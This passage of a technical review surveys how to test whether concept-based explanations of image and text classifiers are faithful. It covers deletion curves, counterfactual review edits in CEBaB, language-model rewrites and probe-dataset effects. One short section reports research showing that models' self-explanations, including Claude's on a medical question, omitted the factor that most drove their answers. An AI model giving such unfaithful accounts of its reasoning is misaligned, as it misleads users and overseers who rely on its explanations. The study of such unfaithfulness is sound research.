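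Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful. Their reason is that most of the methods learn a class's concepts only from images of that class, so the concepts work badly on images of other classes. This softens the verdict, because a user who only wants to know what raised the zebra score of a zebra picture may not mind. But an explanation of why a model chose "bedroom" over "living room" needs both scores, so the requirement to cover all classes seems right in that case. Jacovi and Goldberg would also object to a yes-or-no verdict, because every explanation simplifies and so fails somewhere. They ask for degrees of faithfulness, which SURF's numbers provide, although Kumar and Ahuja's conclusion is yes-or-no.

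### What carries over to human-labelled concepts

None of the seven methods uses human labels, so their numerical results do not apply to explanations based on human concept judgements. The general formula still applies, because the concept values in $E(x)$ can come from any source. The requirements for a good measure also apply, and a weighted sum of human concept values already meets the simplicity requirement. Researchers could adapt the randomisation check by shuffling the human labels between photographs and seeing whether the score gets worse.

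The main difference is that SURF computes concept values from the network's activations, whereas a person computes theirs from the photograph. For an explanation based on a human concept vector $h$, the error therefore has two sources:

$$F(x) - S(h) = \big[F(x) - S(\hat{c})\big] + \big[S(\hat{c}) - S(h)\big]$$

The first bracket is the error in the rule, and the second is the error from the person and the model assigning different concept values. In the daybed example the rule is exact, so all the error is in the second bracket. An ordinary classifier has no $\hat{c}$, so researchers can measure only the total error and cannot tell bad weights from a disagreement about what is in the picture.

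Kumar and Ahuja exclude concept bottleneck models because, they argue, merging the explanation with the model removes the need to check faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg instead treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim to verify. They point to attention weights, which researchers read as built-in explanations of language models until later work cast doubt on them. Jacovi and Goldberg are surely right about explanations that use human concept values, since the daybed model is a bottleneck model and the person's explanation of it was still wrong.

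### Relying on the concept inside the model

Internal reliance concerns the effect of changing something. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an early version for text, called erasure: delete the words that an explanation marks as most relevant and see whether the decision changes. Concept researchers apply the same idea to activations. In *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2024) define the faithfulness of a concept as the average change in output over the $T$ tokens (words or pieces of words) of a text:

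$$\gamma = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \delta\big(z(a_t),\, z(\xi(a_t))\big)$$

Here $a_t$ is the activations at token $t$, $z$ is the rest of the network, $\xi$ is the change made to the activations, and $\delta$ measures the difference between the two outputs. If a concept corresponds to a direction $u$, the two standard changes are

$$\xi_{\text{remove}}(a) = a - \frac{u \cdot a}{u \cdot u}\, u, \qquad \xi_{\text{add}}(a) = a + \varepsilon u$$

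Removal takes out the component along $u$. Addition takes a tiny step in that direction, as TCAV does. Li and colleagues consider three choices for $\delta$: the change in one class's score, in the whole output distribution, or in the training loss. They rejected the combination of small additions and training loss as unreliable after checking whether repeated measurements agreed.

Deletion and insertion curves extend the test to a ranked list of concepts. For a deletion curve, the researcher removes concepts from the most to the least important and plots the model's accuracy or class score. For an insertion curve, the researcher starts with no concepts and adds them in the same order. If the ranking is good, the deletion curve falls steeply and the insertion curve rises steeply. Papers score deletion curves differently. *FACE* reports the area over the curve, so higher is better, whereas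 in *CRAFT* and *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023), lower deletion scores are better.

*COCKATIEL* (2023) applied both curves to a language model that classifies film reviews. Removing concepts in order of estimated importance damaged the model's scores more than removing them in random order, and much more than removing them in reverse. This is good evidence for the ranking, but the curves do not test whether the concepts' names are accurate. They also fail to distinguish some ranking methods at a network's second-to-last layer, where *A Holistic Approach* proves that four common ways of estimating importance all achieve the best possible deletion and insertion scores.

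Explanation methods can rank in the opposite order depending on whether they are scored by deletion or by output reproduction. On the deletion score in *FACE*, CRAFT beats ICE on all three datasets with both networks tested, for example by 0.752 to 0.484 on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. On SURF's probability error, ICE beats CRAFT on all three object classifiers. The networks and datasets differ, so the comparison is not controlled, but it suggests that the two tests measure different things.

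Kumar and Ahuja consider deletion scores unreliable because nobody knows how to delete one concept without disturbing others, and because the altered activations may be ones the network would never produce. For example, projecting the concept direction (1, 1) out of the activations (3, 1) gives (1, −1). Many networks never produce negative activations, so their behaviour at that point may have little to do with their behaviour on real photographs. This second objection is weaker for a bottleneck model with yes-or-no concepts, because switching "bed" from 1 to 0 gives the label predictor a value it often receives.

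Finding a concept inside a model does not show that the output depends on it. *NeuroFaith* (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, 2026) separates a concept's presence from its influence when scoring explanations that language models write for their own answers. The method extracts the concepts named in an explanation and calculates the share that pass a test inside the model. The test can be for detection (whether the concept is readable from the hidden states) or importance (whether it affects the answer).

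Bhan and colleagues used detection for questions with a hidden intermediate step, such as which country the director of the film *Persona* comes from. A faithful explanation should name the intermediate answer that the model itself computed, which here is Ingmar Bergman. When the largest model they tested on these questions (27 billion parameters) answered correctly, the intermediate answer it named could be read from its hidden states 68.8% of the time. They call this a strong indication that the concept matters for the answer, but it is weaker evidence than seeing the answer change when the concept is removed.

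### Matching human labels

Formally, Schmalwasser and colleagues call a concept projection $\pi_\theta$ faithful if its parameters $\theta$ minimise the expected error against the true concept labels $c$ on the task's own inputs:

$$\arg\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,c)\sim P_{\text{task}}}\big[L(\pi_\theta(a(x)),\, c)\big]$$

$P_{\text{task}}$ is the distribution of inputs and labels in the task, and $L$ is a loss function that measures the mismatch. A faithful projection recovers the expected label, so if seven in ten annotators would tick "bed" for photographs like the one being scored, the score should be 0.7. But under a literal reading of the definition, the best available projection counts as faithful, however bad it is. If the frozen network has discarded the information that distinguishes curved beaks from straight ones, even the best projection will predict beak shape poorly, so any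 claim of faithfulness has to be reported with the size of the error.

Defining faithfulness as label agreement means testing the model against human labels, whereas output reproduction and internal reliance test the explanation against the model's behaviour. A model can therefore fail the label agreement test even when an explanation of it passes the other two.

Schmalwasser and colleagues' argument about random projections supplies an extreme case. Suppose the activations lie in a subspace with $m$ dimensions and orthonormal basis $U$, and the network's last layer multiplies them by a matrix $W$. Let $P$ be a random matrix with at least $m$ rows, and call the entries of $Pa$ "bed", "sofa" and so on. The names are meaningless, but the activations are fully recoverable from the scores, so a new last layer can give exactly the network's class scores:

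$$W\, U\, (PU)^{\dagger} (Pa) = Wa$$

The symbol $\dagger$ denotes the pseudoinverse, which here undoes the projection. The new model reproduces the original outputs exactly, and because its new layer is a weighted sum, it also meets Kumar and Ahuja's requirement of simplicity. Changing the score called "bed" will generally change the output, so the new model does rely on that score. We can tell that the score has nothing to do with beds only by comparing it with human labels.

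The opposite failure is also possible. In Rountree and colleagues' cardinal example, a projection could detect "red plumage" perfectly and so pass label agreement, but an explanation citing plumage would fail internal reliance.

Jacovi and Goldberg advise against any use of human labels in faithfulness tests, because such labels bring in people's ideas about what the model should do, and an explanation has to work for the model's mistakes too. This is a sound objection to treating label agreement as evidence about why a model produced an output. But the explanation "bedroom, because there is a bed" contains two claims, that some score raised the output and that the score stands for beds. The second claim is partly about the meaning of a human word, so testing it seems to require human judgements.

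### The daybed photographs under each test

In the daybed example, the person explained both photographs with "bedroom, because there is a bed", although the model detected no bed in either. The last row of the table covers the case where the reference labels match the person's list.

| Test | Daybed by a window | Second photograph |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output reproduction, top class | fails: "bedroom" instead of "living room" | passes: both "bedroom" |
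| Output reproduction, probability error | fails: 0.98 | partly fails: 0.26 |
| Internal reliance, removing "bed" | fails: nothing changes | fails: nothing changes |
| Internal reliance, adding "bed" | passes: output becomes "bedroom" | passes: lead of "bedroom" grows from 1 to 6 |
| Label agreement (of the model) | fails: two of three concepts wrong | fails: two of three concepts wrong |

The second photograph shows that fidelity alone is too lenient, because the top classes match even though the probabilities differ. The two reliance tests give opposite results. Adding a bed changes the output, which shows that the model responds to beds in general. Removing one changes nothing because the model's value for "bed" was already 0, so no detected bed contributed to this output. Removal is the relevant test for explaining a decision the model has already made.

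An explanation from the model's own values passes both tests. "Living room, because there is a sofa" reproduces the first output exactly, and removing the sofa changes the output to "bedroom" by 1 to 0. This holds even if the reference labels count the daybed as a bed, in which case the model fails label agreement. If the labels count it as a sofa, the model passes label agreement and the person is wrong. Strictly, label agreement depends on average error over a whole task, so two photographs are not enough to determine it.

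### Faithful and convincing explanations

None of these tests measures plausibility, and Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system whose explanations can be plausible without being at all faithful. The system highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when the model is wrong. Users learn to trust the model when the highlighting looks sensible, and they make better decisions, although the highlighting never shows what the model relied on.

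A real model may also rely on something that people find odd. When *FACE* compared explanations for the class "gray hair", CRAFT's top concept was hair, while the paper's own method picked out facial features. Most people would prefer CRAFT's explanation, but the other one did better on deletion and insertion in that dataset, so it is probably closer to what the network used.

*CBX-Bench* (Karadag, Oklan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for explanations from concept bottleneck models, does not separate faithfulness from plausibility. Five multimodal language models, which accept images as well as text, rate each explanation from 1 to 9. The top rating is for a "highly faithful, coherent explanation a domain expert would find convincing". One criterion is called concept faithfulness, but the models use it to judge whether the weights reflect "plausible discriminative importance".

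The judges see the image, its correct class, the model's prediction and the five concepts that contributed most to that prediction. The contributions are calculated from the model's own concept scores and weights, so they describe its actual computation. However, the benchmark rescales the five contributions to add up to one, which hides how much of the class score they account for. The judges also don't see what happens when a concept changes. As a result, they cannot test whether the explanation reproduces the model's output or whether the model relies on these concepts internally.

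To validate the ratings, Karadag and colleagues collected 2,700 human judgements. For each of 900 pairs of explanations, three people, mostly students, chose the more useful one or called them equal. All three agreed on only 283 pairs. Where people had a clear preference, the judges' combined scores matched it 70.7% of the time, against 50% for random ranking. The match rate was 83.3% where people were unanimous. With ties included, it was 56.9%, against 34.9% by chance.

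These results support using the judges as a stand-in for people's opinions about usefulness, but they don't justify the word "faithful" in the scale, because nobody compared the ratings with a measure of what the models relied on. Karadag and colleagues caution that their rankings do not prove the top explanation is fully faithful. They also point out that the ratings differ from accuracy, since the most accurate model on a 100-class version of ImageNet had the lowest-rated explanations. That difference does not show that the ratings measure faithfulness.

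The less faithful explanation will sometimes get the higher rating. Suppose a bottleneck model counts sky towards "bedroom", as the surrogate in the first section did. A faithful explanation would include sky, and would probably score lower for relevance than one that left it out.

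## Human concept labels as descriptions of the input

The objection that human-labelled explanations describe a hypothetical decision depends on treating a concept value as the annotator's judgement. A defender of these explanations can reply that it is a property of the input. "The review praises the food" is a statement about the review, and it would still be true if the annotator had mislabelled the review. One can then ask how a model's output depends on whether a review praises the food, with the annotator's labels serving as measurements of that property. Similarly, an explanation of a flood can cite rain gauge readings, even though the gauge did not help cause the flood, because the readings measure the rain that did.

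This reply treats the concept values in the explanation as properties of the input that a person has measured, rather than as that person's judgements. An annotator's judgement that a review praises the food had no influence on the model's output, but the praise itself may have. Human labels are also the right variable for this purpose, not a substitute for the model's own concept values, because a restaurant owner who wants to know whether a rating model responds to service means service as people understand it.

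Human concept labels describe the input. A further step is needed to find out whether the model's output depends on what they describe.

### The effect of changing one concept

The causal effect of a concept on a model's output is the change in output when someone edits the input in that concept alone. Let $x^{c}$ be a review in which the concept has value $c$, $x^{c'}$ the same review edited so that the value is $c'$, and $F$ the model's list of class probabilities:

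$$\text{effect} = F(x^{c'}) - F(x^{c})$$

Averaging over many reviews gives the effect for a whole dataset. This test changes the text instead of the model's activations, so unlike tests of internal reliance, it doesn't require access to the model's internals.

A regression on human concept labels can misestimate how much a concept affects a model's output. Suppose a model reads only the sentence about food in a restaurant review and outputs "positive" when that sentence is favourable. Half of all reviews praise the food, half praise the service, and the two opinions agree in 90% of reviews. The model then outputs "positive" for 90 of every 100 reviews that praise the service and 10 of every 100 that criticise it. The positive rate differs by 80 percentage points between the two groups, even though editing the service sentence never changes the output.

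If the dataset has labels for service but not for food, a linear regression gives service a weight of 0.8, and more data does not correct this. With correct labels for both concepts, the regression gives the correct weights, 1 for food and 0 for service. If a tenth of the food labels are wrong at random, it gives both concepts a weight of 0.49.

In *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) prove a general result about this problem. They call an explanation method order-faithful if it ranks one concept above another exactly when its causal effect is larger. For any data-generating process, they construct a slightly different one with a hidden common cause, and a model for which a method that uses only the observed data ranks two effects in the wrong order. The theorem shows that such errors are always possible,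 but not how common they are. To measure how often they occur, researchers need inputs in which someone has changed one concept.

### Restaurant reviews with one aspect changed

In *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) built such a dataset from 2,299 OpenTable restaurant reviews. The concepts are food, service, ambiance and noise. Each is labelled positive, negative or unknown, where "unknown" means the review expresses no opinion on it.

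Crowdworkers received a review and a goal, such as making its opinion of the food negative or removing that opinion, and edited the review to meet the goal while keeping everything else the same. This produced 15,089 texts, including the originals. Five workers then labelled the aspects of each text, and five gave it an overall rating from one to five stars. In 99% of the edits, the majority label matched the editor's goal.

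Two texts that come from the same original and differ in one aspect label form an edit pair. Running a model on both texts gives a measured effect, which one can compare with an explanation method's estimate $M$. The error is the average distance $d$ between the two over the set $D$ of edit pairs:

$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(x^{c},\,x^{c'}) \in D} d\big(F(x^{c'}) - F(x^{c}),\; M(x^{c}, c')\big)$$

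Abraham and colleagues use three distances. Cosine distance compares only the directions of the two effects, a second distance compares only their sizes, and Euclidean distance reflects both. Zero is a perfect score on each.

The table gives the results for BERT, a language model from 2018 that they trained to predict the star rating.

| Method | How it estimates the effect | Direction | Size | Both |
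| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | subtracts two random lists of probabilities | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| Matched review | finds another review with the aspect labels the edited one should have, and subtracts outputs | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| CONEXP | subtracts the average outputs for reviews with each label | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| S-Learner | fits a logistic regression from aspect labels to the model's outputs | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
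| TCAV | measures sensitivity along a concept direction in the activations | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| ConceptSHAP | divides credit for the model's performance among concepts | 1.11 | 0.56 | 1.25 |
| CausaLM | trains a second version of the model that lacks the concept | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| INLP | removes directions that reveal the concept from the activations | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.80 |

Abraham and colleagues emphasise that the matched review, meant as a simple baseline, beats almost every published method on direction and size. For explanations based on human labels, S-Learner's result is more interesting, because S-Learner is the same kind of surrogate as the "bedroom" sum. It had the lowest Euclidean error for all four models that predicted five-star ratings, ahead of every method that uses the model's internals.

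The comparison somewhat favoured S-Learner and the matched review, which know which aspect changes and to what value. TCAV and ConceptSHAP don't know the direction of the change, and CausaLM and INLP can only estimate the effect of removing an opinion. When the task was only to separate good reviews from bad ones, the matched review did much better than S-Learner (0.19 against 0.31 with BERT). Both methods got their labels for the test reviews from a classifier trained on human labels, not directly from people. Still, the comparison supports the measuring-instrument reply, because labels that describe the text were at least as useful for estimating effects as the model's internal state. The surrogates' estimates were nevertheless far from the measured effects.

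The edit pairs also show differences between the model and the people who rated the reviews. The table below gives the average change in stars when an aspect goes from negative to positive.

| Aspect | Human ratings | BERT's predictions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

Abraham and colleagues describe the aspects' effects on BERT's predictions and on human ratings as well aligned, and the order of the effects does align. But service shifts BERT's prediction almost 50% more than it shifts human ratings. Here, the human labels helped show a difference between how BERT and people weigh the aspects.

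### Edits written by language models

Human edits are expensive, so later researchers used language models to write them. Gat and colleagues had ChatGPT change one aspect of a CEBaB review while keeping the others fixed, and used the change in the explained model's output as their estimate of that aspect's effect. Averaged over the three distances and five explained models, the error was 0.30 when the prompt to ChatGPT included a few examples. Using a matched review instead gave an error of 0.58, and using a randomly chosen one gave 0.66. A much smaller model trained on pairs of reviews and human edits had a slightly lower error than ChatGPT, 0.28.

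These scores rely on the assumptions that human edits are the right standard and that a language model changes only what it was asked to change. Later work has cast doubt on both.

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) studies how much a property of a response, such as length or positive sentiment, affects its score from a reward model. Reward models score a language model's responses to guide its training. Comparing average scores for responses with and without the property has the same flaw as comparing good-service and bad-service reviews. Asking OpenAI's GPT-4o to change the property creates another problem, because GPT-4o also corrects typing errors and tidies the formatting.

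Their solution is to rewrite twice. If $y$ has the property, GPT-4o rewrites it without the property to produce $y'$, then rewrites $y'$ to restore the property, producing $y''$. They then use $R(y'') - R(y')$, where $R$ is the reward model's score, so that both texts being compared are GPT-4o rewrites.

To test this, the researchers added typing errors to film reviews that start with a vowel. An opening vowel should have almost no effect on the score. One such review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant but also corrected the spelling, which raised the score to −5.6. Comparing the original with this rewrite suggests that an opening vowel lowers the score by two points. A second rewrite started with a vowel again and also scored −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gives an estimated effect of zero. Across the dataset, as they added more errors, the double-rewrite estimate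 stayed near zero while the other two estimates moved away from it.

The side effects cancel out only if they are the same on average in both directions and add to the score independently of the property under study. A rewriter that always lengthens a response when asked to make it more helpful, and shortens it when asked to make it less helpful, would break the first condition. The second rewrite would then not separate the effect of length from that of helpfulness.

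Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, question the human edits and replace the human editors with equations and GPT-4o. The equations describe how concepts depend on one another. They draw concept values from these equations, and GPT-4o writes a text that expresses the values. To change a concept, they set its new value, recompute every concept that depends on it, and have GPT-4o write the text again with the same outline and invented author. The three datasets contain interviews with nurses about workplace violence, descriptions of symptoms, and personal statements by job applicants.

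In the interviews, for example, the equation for a nurse's department adds 0.5 for men, a term for race (0 for African American nurses), a constant of 0.4 and random noise, and rounds the result. If the noise is 0.8, an African American man gets 1.7, which rounds to 2 and means psychiatry. Changing the gender to female lowers the sum to 1.2, which rounds to 1 and means intensive care. The measured effect of gender therefore includes the effect of working in a different department. CEBaB's editors kept other aspects fixed, so the two benchmarks define the effect of a concept differently. Both definitions are legitimate, but anyone who claims that gender mattered should make clear which one they are using.

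Language-model edits did badly on the new benchmark. The table shows averages over three datasets and five explained models. Order agreement is how often the method correctly identifies which of two changes has the larger effect on a class's probability.

| Method | Error | Order agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Match by similarity, using a model trained on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Match by predicted concept labels | 0.45 | 0.69 |
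| Edit by a language model (Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 0.55 | 0.49 |

Toker and colleagues conclude that a good score on benchmarks like CEBaB shows only that a model edits text as a person would, since people and language models both change as few words as possible. That may be part of the explanation, but a simpler one is that the reference effect may include changes in dependent concepts. If it does, an edit that correctly changes one concept alone will give a different effect.

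A comparison of four prompts gives inconclusive evidence on this. One prompt told Gemini to keep all other concepts fixed, and another let dependent concepts change. The paper calls the second prompt the best, but in its own results the first has the lower average error (0.54 against 0.57). Letting dependent concepts change evidently did not help, perhaps because Gemini could only guess at the equations. The matching methods, by contrast, used texts that the same equations and writer had produced.

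Even the best method made errors that would matter in practice. When GPT-4o assessed job applicants, the three concepts with the largest measured effects were work experience, education and race. The best matching method listed education, work experience and age, so a user would not have learned that race was among the top three.

### Language models as annotators

In *LIBERTy*, the equations set the concept values, and people only check that the texts express them. Thirteen annotators found 94.2% of the intended values in the texts on average, but only 84.7% in the personal statements. For the remaining values, the benchmark may record a change that a reader cannot see in the text.

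In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) use no human labels. GPT-4o lists the concepts in a question, assigns their values and writes versions of the question with one concept replaced or removed. Matton and colleagues give each version to the model under study 50 times and measure how far the distribution of answers shifts. They define faithfulness differently again, as the correlation between each concept's effect on the answers and how often the model's explanations cite it.

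They tested three models released in 2023 and 2024 on 30 questions designed to reveal social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams.

| Model | Social bias questions | Medical questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 | 0.30 |

The uncertainty ranges overlap widely (0.42 to 1.00 for GPT-3.5 on the bias questions, 0.24 to 0.86 for GPT-4o), so the ranking is weak evidence about which model gives the most faithful explanations. Individual cases are more informative. One medical question described a young woman who had collapsed at cheerleading practice. The concept with the largest effect on Claude's answers was her mental state on arrival, at 0.32, but Claude's explanations never mentioned it. They always mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07.

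With this approach, researchers can study concepts that nobody has labelled. Like the measuring-instrument reply, it treats concept values as facts about the text. But the instrument is now another language model, which Matton and colleagues acknowledge sometimes makes mistakes. They also say that the method can fail when concepts are correlated. For example, if a question mentions a pregnancy, deleting the word "woman" still leaves the patient's sex obvious. The measured effect of sex could then be close to zero even if the model relies on the patient's sex.

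### What the edits leave uncertain

Even a perfect edit does not reveal the steps between input and output. In the daybed photograph, the model detected a sofa where the person saw a bed, and it output "living room". If someone paints out the daybed, leaving only the window, the output changes to "bedroom". The person would therefore say that the bed caused the output "living room". This is true of how the output depends on the photograph, and it would correctly predict the result of the edit. But it would mislead anyone who took it to mean that the model had detected a bed and counted it towards "living room".

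Painting out the bed in the second photograph does not change the output, so the person's explanation of that photograph fails the same test. The measuring-instrument reply therefore does not vindicate every explanation built on human labels, but it does mean that each one contains a claim about the world that an edit can refute.

Real edits rarely change only the intended concept. In one pair from CEBaB, the first text is "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" and the second replaces "hated" with "loved". The dataset labels this as a change in ambiance from negative to unknown. The human rating rises from one star to five, but the labelled change in ambiance is very unlikely to be the reason.

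For 176 combinations of review and goal, the dataset contains two edits, and the ratings of most of these pairs differ by at most one star. Abraham and colleagues regard this noise as minor, which is probably right for averages over hundreds of reviews. But the average effect of service on human ratings is also one star, so a single edit gives an unreliable estimate of the effect in a particular review.

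Labels also affect what researchers are estimating. One review called the food "average". Of five annotators, three labelled the food negative, one positive and one unknown. When an editor changed "average" to "above average", the rating rose from two stars to three. In another review, an editor changed the food from flavourless and rubbery to well cooked, and the rating rose from one star to three. The dataset counts both edits as changes from negative to positive food, although the first changes the review's meaning much less. If annotators consistently counted rude waiters as bad ambiance, the estimated effect of ambiance would partly be an effect of service.

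Only about 1.4% of CEBaB's aspect labels lack a majority, but 12% of the texts have no majority for the overall rating. Abraham and colleagues put every group of related texts containing such a case into the training set to keep the test set unambiguous. The published errors therefore apply to reviews on which most annotators agreed, and may be too low for reviews that people read differently.

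## Fitting an explanation to human labels

An explanation fitted to human labels depends on the model, the photographs people labelled and the vocabulary they used. Changing the labelled data can change the explanation even when the model stays the same.

### One network, two probe datasets

Ramaswamy and colleagues explained their 365-class scene classifier twice, once with ADE20k (19,733 photographs) and once with Pascal (10,103). Both datasets are part of Broden and have labels for objects and their parts. For ten randomly chosen classes, the researchers listed the concepts with the largest weights in each surrogate. Five of the ten classes are shown here.

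| Class | Top concepts with ADE20k | Top concepts with Pascal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bedroom | bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |
| Hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
| Corn field | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tyre, sky, dog, water, signboard |
| Legislative chamber | seat, chair, pedestal, flag, witness stand | microphone, book, paper |
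| Tree farm | tree, hedge, land, path, pole | tree, tent, sheep, mountain, rock |

Beds matter for "bedroom" in both surrogates, but only the Pascal surrogate connects dogs with corn fields, probably because the photographs differ. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal's photographs and 0.5% of ADE20k's. Pascal's bedroom pictures also tend to show a person or an animal asleep on a bed, with little of the room in view.

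There is only one network, so at most one of the two surrogates can describe how it computes "corn field". Both can still capture a real correlation between what annotators see and what the network outputs, each in its own collection of photographs. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore conclude that such explanations apply only to images like those in the probe dataset.

The names of single units also changed with the dataset. Network dissection named 123 units with both datasets, and 60 of them got very different names (the paper's appendix counts 69). Unit 239 was labelled a pool-table detector with ADE20k and a horse detector with Pascal. Other names changed because the datasets use different vocabularies, such as "plant" in ADE20k and "potted plant" in Pascal.

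These units may respond to several things, but Ramaswamy and colleagues reject that explanation because only 7 of the 69 units passed the method's threshold for both names. But this check is weak for rare concepts. If horses cover less than 0.02% of a dataset's image area, their overlap ratio with the unit's most active 0.5% stays below the 0.04 threshold even if the unit responds to every horse. A unit could therefore respond to both horses and pool tables and still fail the check.

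For TCAV, the researchers compared the directions learned from the two datasets for 32 reasonably common concepts. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The average was 0.078 in the paper's text and 0.087 in its table, although each direction separated photographs with the concept from photographs without it fairly well. The two "rock" directions had a similarity of −0.024.

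This result is less serious than it looks, because very different directions can detect the same concept. For example, if two activations, $a_1$ and $a_2$, are equal on every real photograph, the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a similarity of 0, but any given photograph gets the same score from both. Schmalwasser and colleagues report a projection that got 98% of concept values right, although its directions had an average similarity of only 0.02 with those fitted to correct labels.

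But the choice of direction matters for TCAV, which measures how the output responds to a small step along that direction. If the class score is $2a_1 - a_2$, a step along (1, 0) raises the score and a step along (0, 1) lowers it. Two equally good detectors of rocks could therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether rocks raise the class score.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also estimated how much of the network's behaviour could be learned from each dataset. They reset the network's last layer and retrained it on the probe photographs to reproduce the network's original outputs. The retrained layer matched 75.7% of the outputs with ADE20k and 63.7% with Pascal. The same test on a bottleneck model for birds, using photographs from that model's own dataset, gave 89.3%.

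They call these figures upper bounds on what an explanation from each dataset can capture. "Strict upper bound" seems too strong, because the original last layer has the same form and would have matched every output. The fit fell short because there were too few suitable photographs to recover that layer. If they used their usual split, Pascal provided only about 17 training photographs per class. Still, a surrogate that learns from concept labels alone will usually do even worse.

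### What more photographs would fix

Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, calculate how misleading a small probe dataset can be. They treat naming a unit as roughly the reverse of machine learning, because they are searching for a label that matches part of a network instead of a network that matches human labels. They call a name faithful if the concept matches the unit's activity well over the whole population of images, not just the probe dataset. Like label agreement, this sense of "faithful" doesn't require the unit to affect the output.

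One measure of the match is the AUC, the probability that the unit is more active on a random image with the concept than on one without it. Guessing gives 0.5. Suppose there are $n$ images and $|C|$ candidate concepts, and a concept appears in a share $\rho$ of the images. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the measured AUC of every concept is then within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|C|/\delta)}{2\rho(1-\rho)\,n}}$$

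of its true value. With Broden's 1,197 concepts and $\delta = 0.05$, the margin for "dog" is 0.07 in Pascal but 0.23 in ADE20k, where dogs are much rarer. ADE20k is nearly twice as large, yet it gives a much less certain answer about dogs.

Yan and colleagues suggest switching to another measure when a concept is rare. Accuracy settled fastest in their simulations, but it is a poor measure of how well a unit matches a rare concept. In their rare-concept simulation, the unit is active on 5% of images and the concept appears in 0.1%. The two match on 95.08% of images, but they would match on 95% even if the concept never appeared.

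Their guarantee also assumes that the probe images are a random sample of the population that matters. More photographs like Pascal's would make the Pascal result more precise but no closer to the ADE20k result. They propose resampling the probe dataset many times and reporting a set of possible names for each unit, but this has the same limit, because resampling Pascal cannot add the kinds of photograph it lacks.

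Schmalwasser and colleagues address the difference between populations directly. Suppose someone learns concept scores from one collection of images and applies them to another. They use a result from learning theory to bound the average error $J$ on the new images:

$$J_{\text{new}} \le J_{\text{old}} + \tfrac{1}{2}d + \text{sampling error} + \lambda$$

Here $d$ measures how much the two collections differ in the network's activations. It can be estimated by training a classifier to tell from the activations which collection an image came from. If the classifier's error rate is $\epsilon$, then $d \approx 2(1-2\epsilon)$. A classifier that can only guess gives $d = 0$. One that is wrong 10% of the time gives $d = 1.6$, which allows the concept error to rise by 0.8. This guarantees almost nothing, because the error cannot exceed 1.

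The estimate works better for ranking datasets. Its correlation with the actual loss of concept accuracy was above 0.9 on computer-generated images and above 0.85 in a comparison of the bird photographs with Broden. It requires no concept labels for the new images. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probe dataset similar to the model's training data, and the estimate gives a way to measure that similarity.

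The term $\lambda$ is small only if a single rule scores the concept well in both collections, so Schmalwasser and colleagues assume that a concept means the same thing in each. Human labels may not meet that assumption. Network dissection labelled the same unit a computer detector with ADE20k and a television monitor detector with Pascal, and if the annotators labelled screens differently, comparing the images alone would not reveal it.

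### Concepts that are harder to learn than the class

Ramaswamy and colleagues have another objection, which would apply even with an ideal probe dataset. It can be set out as follows:

1. "Bathroom, because there is a toilet" is a correct account of a network only if the network recognises toilets and uses them to recognise bathrooms.
2. A network cannot recognise a class through a concept that is harder to learn than the class.
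3. Many concepts in explanations are harder to learn than the classes they explain.
4. So those explanations are not correct accounts of the network.

The paper's own conclusion is more cautious: the finding calls the explanations' correctness into question.

To support premise 3, the researchers trained a linear classifier for each concept on the activations of a pretrained network. They scored it by average precision, which is high when photographs with the concept rank above those without it. They adjusted the scores as if every concept and class appeared in one photograph in 365 for scenes and one in 200 for birds. The median adjusted score was 7.6% for Broden's concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes. For birds, it was 2.3% for concepts and 65.9% for species.

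They then checked the concepts that appear in actual explanations. For each of ten randomly chosen scene classes, they took the five most important concepts according to a method that splits a prediction into concept directions. Every class had at least one concept that was harder to learn than the class itself, and for bathrooms and kitchens, all five concepts were harder.

| Class and its score | Scores of the five concepts |
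| --- | --- |
| Bathroom, 43.3 | toilet 39.9, shower 18.8, countertop 12.6, bathtub 11.1, screen door 9.6 |
| Kitchen, 33.9 | work surface 24.8, stove 18.2, cabinet 10.3, refrigerator 8.8, doorframe 2.8 |
| Art gallery, 27.4 | binder 42.6, drawing 10.8, painting 10.5, frame 2.5, sculpture 0.7 |
| Indoor store, 20.4 | shanties 72.5, patty 18.5, bookcase 13.5, shelf 4.2, cup 1.3 |

The concept scores came from a separate network trained on ImageNet, not from the scene classifier. This seems to be a minor problem. Toilets might be much easier to read from one network than from the other, but Ramaswamy and colleagues also tried a network trained on the scene dataset and found no significant difference.

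The comparison is still uneven. The class scores come from a network trained for those classes, whereas the concept scores come from linear classifiers added to a frozen network, some trained on as few as 11 positive examples. A low concept score may partly reflect a shortage of labels.

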